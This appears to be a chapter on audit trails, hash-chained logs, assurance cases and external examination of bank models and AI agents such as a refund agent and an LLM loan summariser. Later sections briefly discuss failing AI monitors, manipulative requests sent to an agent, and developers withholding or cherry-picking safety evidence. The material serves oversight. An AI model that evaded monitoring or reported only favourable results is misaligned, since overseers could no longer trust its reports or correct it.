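If the head of model risk tells the board that the loan-default model is fit for use, a director or auditor who did none of the work can check that claim only through the bank's records. An evidence trail is a set of linked records that lets an outsider trace a claim about a model back to the tests, data and decisions behind it.

| Record | What an outsider can learn | What stays uncertain |
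|---|---|---|
| Development document | Why developers chose this design and target | Whether they chose well |
| Data record | Where each input came from and which loans developers left out | Whether the source was right |
| Validation report | Which tests validators ran, and the results | Whether other tests would have found a fault |
| Approval | Who accepted the risk, for which uses and on what conditions | Whether staff kept to the conditions |
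| Change log | What changed, when, and who authorised it | Changes nobody logged |
| Monitoring reports | How the model has performed since launch | Outcomes that haven't happened yet |
| Findings register | Known weaknesses and their repairs | Weaknesses nobody has found |
| Decision log | What the model did in one case | Whether the decision was right |

The records need links between them. A report that gives an AUC of 0.75 is of little use if nobody can tell which model version or which loans produced the figure.

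*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was live, which prompt it used and who approved it, but the answers are scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. Developers' tools usually record settings and data but often omit approvals. The paper proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same time-stamped log as technical changes.

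### Reconstructing a refused loan

Suppose an applicant asks why a bank refused them a loan 18 months ago. An employee compares the record made at the time with what the bank's systems show today.

| | Record made at the time | Today's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $48,000 | $61,000 |
| Debts | $19,000 | $11,000 |
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Predicted risk | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Cut-off for refusal | 8% | 9% |
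| Main reasons | Income and debts | None |
| Human review | An officer let the refusal stand | Not shown |

Since the refusal, the applicant has received a raise and paid off some debt, developers have updated the model, and the risk committee has moved the cut-off. After these ordinary changes, no one could explain the refusal using today's systems alone.

The employee then runs version 3.2 on the stored inputs and gets 8.6% again. The match shows that the record is complete and that the refusal followed from the model and the cut-off, but not that the inputs were correct. The stored payslip gives an income of $58,000, so somebody mistyped the income when entering it. With the right income, version 3.2 predicts a risk of 7.1%, and the bank should have approved the loan.

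*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that many systems log enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. It proposes a six-part record that includes the thresholds in force and any human override. For an override, the bank should record what the officer looked at as well as the outcome, because the word "reviewed" doesn't show whether the officer opened the payslip.

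The bank should also store the reasons it gave. Recalculating them later with SHAP can produce different reasons because the reference group has changed. Asking someone to explain the decision afterwards is even less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay, which reruns a decision on its recorded inputs, from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

None of this works if the bank has deleted version 3.2. OSFI expects institutions to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. Old disputes are another good reason to keep them.

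### Reconstructing an LLM's summary

Now suppose that a loan officer refused the application after reading a summary that mentioned a missed payment. To investigate, the bank needs more records:

- the summary the officer read, with any corrections
- the original documents and the text the document-reading service extracted from them
- the pages the search step retrieved
- the full prompt, including standing instructions
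- the settings, such as temperature
- the supplier's exact version of the LLM

An employee reruns the summariser, and this time the summary doesn't mention a missed payment. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that an auditor can't tell whether such a difference comes from random sampling, a changed model or a changed input. Good records can rule out a changed input, and they can also rule out a changed model if the supplier still offers the old version.

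A rerun may still produce a different output, even at a temperature of zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore proposes that companies record the hardware and software that run the model, the numerical precision of its weights and whether the way servers batch requests can affect the output. A bank that rents an LLM usually can't get all these details.

The stored summary is therefore the best evidence of what the officer read, while reruns help explain why the summariser wrote it. If six of 20 reruns falsely report a missed payment, the summariser is prone to this mistake. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the original could have been an unlucky run. Whether the applicant actually missed a payment matters more, and the bank can settle that by reading the stored bank statements.

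The refund agent is harder to replay because a rerun could pay the customer twice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proposes labelling each tool as safe or unsafe to run again, and saving whatever the agent read from other systems, such as the account balance at that moment. It also proposes deriving each random choice from a recorded key, so that investigators can change one step without changing the randomness in the others. Developers can build this in without any drawback, but they can't add it afterwards. Nobody has yet tried the full specification on a live system.

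Having a log doesn't guarantee that the bank can reconstruct a decision. The refund agent's trace could list every tool call and still not show who had authorised the agent to pay up to $200. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) built 64 artificial sets of agent records and removed or damaged some of the information. The task was to judge whether each set contained enough information to answer questions such as who acted and under what authority. A simple check that a trace existed overstated what the records could establish in 75% of cases. A method that examined each question separately never overstated it, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Solozobov chose how to damage the records, so the 75% isn't an estimate for real companies.

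### Showing that nobody changed the records

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and constructing a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the bank records the model file's hash in the validation report, the approval and every decision record, an outsider can confirm that they all concern the same model, even if a developer has used the label "3.2" for two different files.

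The bank can do the same with data by keeping a snapshot, which is a fixed copy made at a given moment. It needs this copy because its databases overwrite old values. The snapshot's hash shows whether the loans in the archive are the ones validators tested.

To make a log tamper-evident, the bank can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hₜ is the hash of entry *t*. Suppose an employee rewrites the officer's reason in entry 5,000 of a log with 60,000 entries. The hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The employee could recalculate the other 55,000 in seconds, so the bank should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its external auditor, every day. The rewritten log will no longer match the auditor's copy.

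A hash chain protects an entry only after somebody has made it, so a false reason that an officer typed on the day still has a valid hash. The chain also can't be used to detect decisions that never reached the log, so the bank should check that the number of logged decisions equals the total number of approvals and refusal letters.

### Keeping personal data and deleting it

The main difficulty with keeping loan files is privacy. They contain payslips and bank statements, and the longer the bank keeps them, the more people a leak could harm. EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it. Storage is cheap by comparison. If each of the 40,000 files that officers handle in a year takes up 5 megabytes, together they fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

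A bank can keep a log that nobody can alter and still meet a duty to delete personal data. It keeps the data in a separate store and puts only its hash in the log. When the retention period ends, it deletes the data and leaves the chain intact. Someone can sometimes recover data from a plain hash by guessing, for example by hashing every whole-dollar income up to $1 million and seeing which one matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the data.

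After the deletion, nobody can fully reconstruct the decision, so the retention period should reflect how long disputes can take to arise. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, which would cover the applicant refused 18 months ago.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years but its logs for only six months. After 18 months, a company that kept both for the minimum period could describe its model in detail but would have no record of what the model did in a particular applicant's case. Banks may have to keep logs for longer, because the Act makes the logs part of the documentation they keep under EU financial services law.

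### What the rules require

| Source | Required contents | Records of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance (rescinded) | Development and validation documents that an unfamiliar reader can follow, plus an inventory | Not specified |
| 2026 guidance | "Adequate" documentation and "sufficient" inventory information | Not specified |
| OSFI's E-23, Appendix 1 | Six facts about every model, and 11 more if its risk isn't negligible | Not specified |
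| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Logs, but with no minimum contents for credit scoring |

The most useful test of documentation came from the 2011 guidance, in which the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve wanted enough detail for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank can apply this test by giving the documents to a validator from another team and asking what the model does when income is missing. The regulators also noted that people who know a model well may see little value in describing it, so they told banks to provide incentives for good documentation.

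The Federal Reserve's 2026 text has two sentences on documentation. They describe its benefits, such as continuity and tracking exceptions, but don't define "adequate". A bank that wants a standard can keep using the old test.

For every model, OSFI's appendix requires an ID, a description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin. Models with more than negligible risk also need a version, deployment date, reviewer, approver, dependencies, data sources, approved uses, limitations, latest review date, monitoring status and next review date. An outsider can check in minutes whether a bank has filled in all 17 fields, but not whether the entries are true. The list includes the model's version but doesn't mention earlier ones, so a bank that overwrites that field at each update loses track of which version it used to refuse an applicant 18 months ago. OSFI separately expects documentation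 of the model's assumptions, tests and data, and of how experts' judgement affected its output.

The AI Act's technical documentation covers a system's design, data and testing. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, also requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A credit-scoring company has no such list to follow, so it has to decide for itself whether to log the score cut-off.

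These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines.

Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, if the system is on the Annex III list. Lawyers could disagree about whether this right has been postponed along with the logging duties. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that it applies before those duties do, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in practice it follows the postponed timetable.

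The wording of the amended Article 113 supports both an earlier and a later start date for Article 86. It delays only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But one of the delayed parts contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A bank with EU customers would be wise to keep decision records now, since it can't recreate them later if a court adopts the earlier date.

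### Tying evidence to a claim

An assurance case explains why anyone should believe a model works, which a folder of records alone does not. It starts with a claim about the system in a stated context and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each, as *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) describes. Engineers have long used such cases to argue that software is safe.

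For the loan-default model, the main claim might be that it estimates twelve-month default risk accurately enough to decide personal-loan applications made directly to the bank. The claim doesn't cover business loans or severe recessions. Suppose other lenders' defaults were also 15% above normal in the year the bank saw 230 defaults instead of 200.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | What could undermine it |
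|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are correct | 200 incomes match the payslips | Validators chose the loans at random | A new source of applications |
| The predictions are at the right level | 230 defaults against 200 predicted, in a bad year for all lenders | The economy explains a similar excess elsewhere | Other lenders' customers may differ |
| The predictions hold for people the bank used to refuse | 30 defaults against 27 predicted among 300 such people | The bank approved them at random | 300 people are too few to reveal a modest error |
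| The bank will notice if the model gets worse | Monthly checks of early arrears | Early arrears have predicted defaults in the past | A change in how the bank reschedules loans |

The third column contains the warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. Reports often leave it out. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a claim that a model is fair because developers trained it with a fairness constraint. The training record proves that they used the constraint, but somebody still has to argue that meeting it makes the decisions fair.

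The smaller claims also depend on one another. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires evidence about the data and the development process as well as test results. If the bank's definition of default omits rescheduled loans, the comparison of 230 with 200 is misleading, even if validators made it carefully.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes substitution as a common step in these arguments, in which evidence about one thing supports a claim about something equivalent. The bank relies on substitution when it uses past borrowers to make a claim about future ones. The substitution failed for the price-comparison website's customers because their incomes did not mean the same thing as past borrowers' incomes. The bank should therefore reopen the case whenever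 its applicants or data sources change.

The people who write an assurance case often want the model approved, so they may look only for supporting evidence. The bank can have validators write the last column. It can also collect evidence as the work proceeds, as *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) recommends, which makes it harder to choose only convenient results at the end.

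### How complete published documentation is

When a bank downloads an LLM, it often gets a model card instead of a development document. A model card briefly summarizes a model's intended use, test results and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019, according to *MetaGAI* (2026).

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found model cards for 99.6% of them and safety information for 75.2%. Much of that information consisted of general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, with no tests reported to support them. Within this group, the more popular models were no better documented than the rest, so a bank can't treat a high download count as a sign of good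 records.

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models into a standard format. Every resulting file had all the required fields, and 99.99% had a description. But only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders. Technical limitations appeared in 16.7% of the files and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8%.

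The software found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 Hugging Face cards listed uses the model was not meant for. It also found usage information under 97 section names, which may explain why a program could miss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that their software's extraction rules may have affected the results, so the lowest figures probably overstate how much is missing.

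Large AI companies also leave gaps in what they disclose about their models. Their average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed between the two editions, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that they disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. A bank usually can't find out about an LLM's training data unless the company discloses it.

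### Complete paperwork for an unreliable model

None of these studies tested whether well-documented models make fewer mistakes. A bank could document and sign off on every step of building a model that wrongly treats annual income as monthly. Writing the documents also takes time that validators could spend on tests, and extensive documentation may make reviewers less suspicious.

This objection is stronger against counting documents than against keeping them. Without the stored payslip, nobody would have found the mistyped income. A record is useful when someone can check a claim against it. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, one figure in the results was wrong, 0.0446 instead of 0.1655, and the error went unnoticed through two adversarial reviews and four readings. A program found it by comparing all 42 figures in the table with the stored results. Even more careful readers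 might have missed it, because the wrong number looked plausible.

A bank can test its records each year by having employees who had no part in the original decisions try to reconstruct 30 randomly chosen refusals. Suppose they reconstruct 24 and fail with six because nobody kept the old cut-off. The bank can fix that gap in a day. If payslips contradict the recorded income in three of the 24, the problem is much more serious, because one in eight of the refusals the bank can check rested on a wrong figure.

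## What outside reviewers ask for and what they can conclude

The employees who reconstruct old refusals and the managers who read their results all work for the bank. Bank examiners, insurance regulators and independent evaluators of AI companies don't work for the organisation they review, but they know much less about its models. They often have only a few weeks, so what they can conclude depends heavily on what they request and who picks the examples.

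### From a request to a conclusion

An examiner reviewing the bank's refund agent and file summariser would first send a written request for the inventory entries, validation reports, open findings and last quarter's monitoring reports. *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, a guide from the accounting firm BNN, predicts that examiners will also ask who is responsible for AI governance. The examiner would learn from these documents what the bank believes about its systems, but would need raw records, such as traces, payment records and loan files, to check those beliefs.

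Before drawing a sample, the examiner needs to know that the list of cases is complete. The payment system shows that the agent made 4,500 refunds last quarter, but the agent's log contains only 4,440. A sample from the log could not include the other 60, which may be the ones most worth examining. The examiner therefore samples from the payment system's list and picks a quarter that ended before the bank knew about the examination.

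If 60 randomly chosen refunds contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 5% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 900 refunds a year. The examiner may also pull 20 refunds that customers complained about. Five errors among those would show what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, but not how often.

Interviews can reveal whether people follow the written procedures. Under the bank's plan, the employee on duty can suspend the agent. The examiner asks the employee on the Saturday shift to demonstrate this, because people asked to describe a procedure tend to recite the manual. If that employee has to phone the supplier to suspend the agent, the bank doesn't have the control it documented.

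In reperformance, the reviewer redoes part of the bank's work. Loan officers checked 200 summaries last month and reported serious errors in 20, or 10%. The examiner's team rechecks a random 50 of the 180 summaries that the officers passed and finds serious errors in three. If the other 130 are similar, the officers missed serious errors in about 11 summaries, and the true rate is about 15%, which is above the bank's 14% threshold for action.

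The examiner can now conclude that officers miss some serious errors, if both sides mean the same thing by "serious". The error rate probably passed the threshold, but the recheck was so small that any rate from about 12% to 24% would fit its result. The recheck doesn't show whether the officers were rushed, had stopped opening the payslips, or missed the errors for some other reason. Unless the problem threatens material financial harm or breaks a law, the examiner will probably record it as an observation, which the bank may ignore, rather than as a Matter Requiring Attention.

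### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a set of topics for reviewing AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and covers what US law had called artificial intelligence, including ordinary tools such as a bank's file summariser. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the 2026 guidance still applies to other models.

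The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each. The last column gives an example of what an examiner might request about the refund agent.

| Pillar | Components | Possible request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The list of permitted actions, to compare with the log |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The reasons for the agent's tier |
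| Control | Human control, in or on the loop; managing model risk; governing data; legal compliance; privacy; cybersecurity | A test refund of $201, to see whether the payment system blocks it |
| Oversight | Accountability and governance; human control, in or on the loop; monitoring of performance; transparency and reporting | The accountable person's name and last quarter's alerts |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A timed drill in which staff suspend the agent |
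| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party risk; internal audit and independent challenge | The traces behind the validation report |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If the refund agent pays within two seconds, an employee on the loop can stop the next mistaken refund but not the current one. The summary also mentions outside agents that deal with a bank through its normal channels. For example, a customer's AI assistant could send the refund agent hundreds of differently worded requests overnight.

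The OCC suggests classifying systems by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the bank lets the system act for itself) and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This supports the second set of weights in the example bank's scoring, which ranked the refund agent above the file summariser.

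Including human oversight in the classification means a low rating can depend on human checks that nobody has tested. OSFI avoids this by having institutions rate a model before they count any controls.

The framework is for examiners and, according to the OCC, sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to use it to assess themselves. Most of the text describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster notes that even how independent a bank's model reviews are may depend on the use case, for instance if the model changes quickly or comes from a supplier.

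A bank still has good reason to read the framework, since its examiners will have read it. But if an examiner finds that nobody can suspend the refund agent, the examiner can't criticise the bank for failing to meet the resilience pillar, and has to show that the gap breaks a law or could cause material harm. The framework may therefore improve the questions examiners ask but do little to get the gap fixed.

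The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. An examiner could reasonably ask to see the edits if a bank said the same about a loan summary.

### State, UK and insurance reviewers

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released its own guide for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

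State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The four largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC, so the states' share of the industry's assets is much smaller. But the 2026 federal guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so the state guide can reach many small banks and lenders that the federal guidance barely covers. By November, states were making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms more concretely what to document, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

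The UK relies on general principles. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets out five: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. They apply to AI models as well as older ones. In October 2025 the PRA held roundtables with firms about AI and model risk. The PRA also expects firms to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and plan fixes for any shortfalls, whereas the OCC tells banks they need not assess themselves against its framework.

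A self-assessment gives an outside reviewer a claim to test. If a bank rates its validation of LLMs as fully compliant, the reviewer can pick one LLM and ask for its validation report. If the reviewer finds a gap, the written rating makes it harder for the bank to claim that everyone already knew about it.

US insurance regulators have drafted a questionnaire, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' (NAIC) *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*. It has four optional exhibits, in which an insurer describes how widely it uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk models work and what kinds of data they take in. The questionnaire addresses bad outcomes for consumers as well as risks to insurers' finances, so its idea of harm is broader than the one in the 2026 banking guidance.

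Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in January 2026, in a pilot due to run through September, according to a vendor's blog post, Containment AI's *NAIC's 2026 AI Evaluation Pilot Is Running* (2026). In August, the association gave an update on its AI work, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* described AI governance as moving from the policy manual into the examination file. Oliveri, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg (2026) of the law firm Hinshaw had similarly told insurers in June to expect regulators to want evidence they can examine, in *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity*.

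The questionnaire's weak point is that the insurer decides which models are high-risk. Suppose an insurer reports 40 AI systems and gives details of the three it rates high-risk. An examiner who studies only those three may miss a claims tool that the insurer wrongly put among the other 37. The examiner could pick five of the 37 at random and ask for the same details, which would take little time. If one of the five is high-risk, the insurer has probably misclassified several others.

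### How firm the rules for generative AI should be

US regulators have mostly argued that it is too early for detailed rules. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that they have signalled that generative and agentic AI change too fast for definitive guidance, and adds that banks must still face the risks. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses. Banks and examiners came to apply the 2011 guidance rigidly, which lends these views some support.

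Banks want flexibility, but many also want to know what examiners will accept. The American Bankers Association welcomed the 2026 guidance for making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. That column agrees that applying the 2011 text rigidly to LLMs created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. But it objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another, while examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who challenges them. On this view, a bank that hears nothing from its regulator still risks misjudging what examiners expect.

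The column also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the 2011 guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. It uses this finding to argue that guidance carries full supervisory weight whatever its label. That goes a little far, because the Act determines which documents agencies must send to Congress before they take effect. The finding doesn't mean that a bank broke the law by departing from the guidance.

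In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general have given Congress this warning and want it to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360 reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat would also give examiners more room to criticise banks.

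Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely, even though the recent guidance stopped short of rules. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) cite six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

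In April the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, which would have let all these groups submit their arguments. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

Banks have financial reasons to test their agents even without firm rules. The American Banker column reports that suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank pays $300,000 a year for a refund agent that causes $2 million of losses, the supplier owes at most $300,000 and the bank's insurer may owe nothing. These incentives are much weaker when customers bear the loss, such as when a faulty summary leads the bank to refuse a loan.

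They also don't seem to be producing controls quickly. The column cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. "Mature" is a loose term, and not all the companies were banks, but the gap is large.

Regulators are right that detailed technical rules would become outdated. For example, a rule requiring banks to run LLMs at a temperature of zero would not have guaranteed identical outputs even in 2025. Rules about evidence can last much longer. Regulators could require a bank to log every payment an agent makes, name the person responsible for it, demonstrate that staff can stop it and let the examiner choose which cases to inspect. These duties would have made sense in 2011 because they don't depend on how the agent works.

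The American Banker column also argues that a policy against unapproved AI tools governs their use only if the bank has evidence that employees comply and a defined consequence if they don't. An examiner can test compliance by comparing the approved list with network records, which may show, for example, that 40 employees use a chatbot that isn't on the list.

Even duties about evidence are a burden, and a small bank with one drafting assistant shouldn't have to build the same records as a bank with 60 agents. Bowman's lighter approach to low-risk uses would help, but it depends on the bank rating its own uses correctly.

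### Resident reviewers at an AI company

An AI developer can also admit outside reviewers by agreement. It could, for example, let a few independent evaluators work in its offices all year, as resident examiners do at the largest banks, and let them publish their findings.

The comparison works well for access, because a resident reviewer can come across problems that nobody would have known to ask about in a document request, such as an employee's complaint that a monitor has been failing for weeks.

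The comparison works less well for authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agencies can take enforcement action. The evaluators need the developer's agreement to get access, and they can't order the company to fix anything. However, they can inform the public more freely. Anyone could read their reports on the developer, whereas US bank examination reports are confidential, so a customer can't find out what examiners thought of the refund agent.

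If the developer reports that its models pose little risk, the evaluators could reasonably agree with the conclusion and still find the evidence poor. Suppose the developer's methods would give a "low risk" result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous should lower that estimate only to 8.6% after reading the report.

The evaluators might also agree only because the current model isn't capable of doing much harm. Their conclusion would no longer hold once the capabilities grow. Similarly, if the refund agent has cost the bank little because it can't pay more than $200 at a time, its record isn't evidence that it could safely handle $20,000. For each new model, the developer would have to show either that the capabilities are still limited or that the safeguards work.

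### Withheld, selected and unreproducible evidence

If a developer leaves the worst failures of its monitoring out of the public version of a report, outsiders who read only that version will think the monitoring is better than it is, even if every sentence they read is true.

Organisations can have good reasons to withhold evidence. A bank shouldn't publish its customers' payslips, or the wording that tricks its AI refund agent. The best compromise is to let an outside reviewer see the material and say publicly whether it changes the conclusion. Readers then rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's word alone.

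Missing evidence limits what a reviewer can conclude. Suppose the examiner asks for 300 random traces of the refund agent, and the bank produces only 285 because the supplier has lost the rest. None of the 285 contains a serious error. If the supplier lost the other 15 at random, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. If it lost them because those runs crashed halfway through a payment, all 15 could be faulty, for an error rate of 5% in the sample. The 285 traces can't show which explanation is right, so the examiner should find out how the others were lost before reporting a rate.

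Evidence the bank selects is even weaker. If the agent makes a serious error in 10% of last quarter's 7,500 cases, the bank still has 6,750 good ones to choose from. An examiner who is given thirty traces picked by the bank would see clean ones whether the agent was excellent or terrible. These traces can help the examiner understand how the agent works, but the examiner can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

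A developer can also select favorable evidence before anyone asks for files. For example, it might run 12 tests and accurately describe only the three with the best results. A reviewer who checks those three will find no mistakes. To detect the omission, the reviewer has to ask for a list of every test the developer ran, including abandoned ones, and compare it with records the developer can't easily edit, such as computing bills.

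Evidence that nobody can reproduce falls between a pass and a failure. Suppose a validation report gives the summariser's accuracy as 95%, but the supplier has since retired that version of the LLM. If the bank kept the outputs, the examiner can recheck them and confirm the 95%. But the examiner can't run the old version on new files to find out whether the bank had chosen easy ones. A test of the new version might give 91%, but that wouldn't show that the old figure was wrong.

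Reviewers therefore need a category for claims they couldn't test. Suppose an examiner checks 16 claims about the refund agent. The evidence supports nine and contradicts two, while the other five depend on logs that the supplier won't release. If the report lists only the two exceptions, the board will assume that the other 14 passed.
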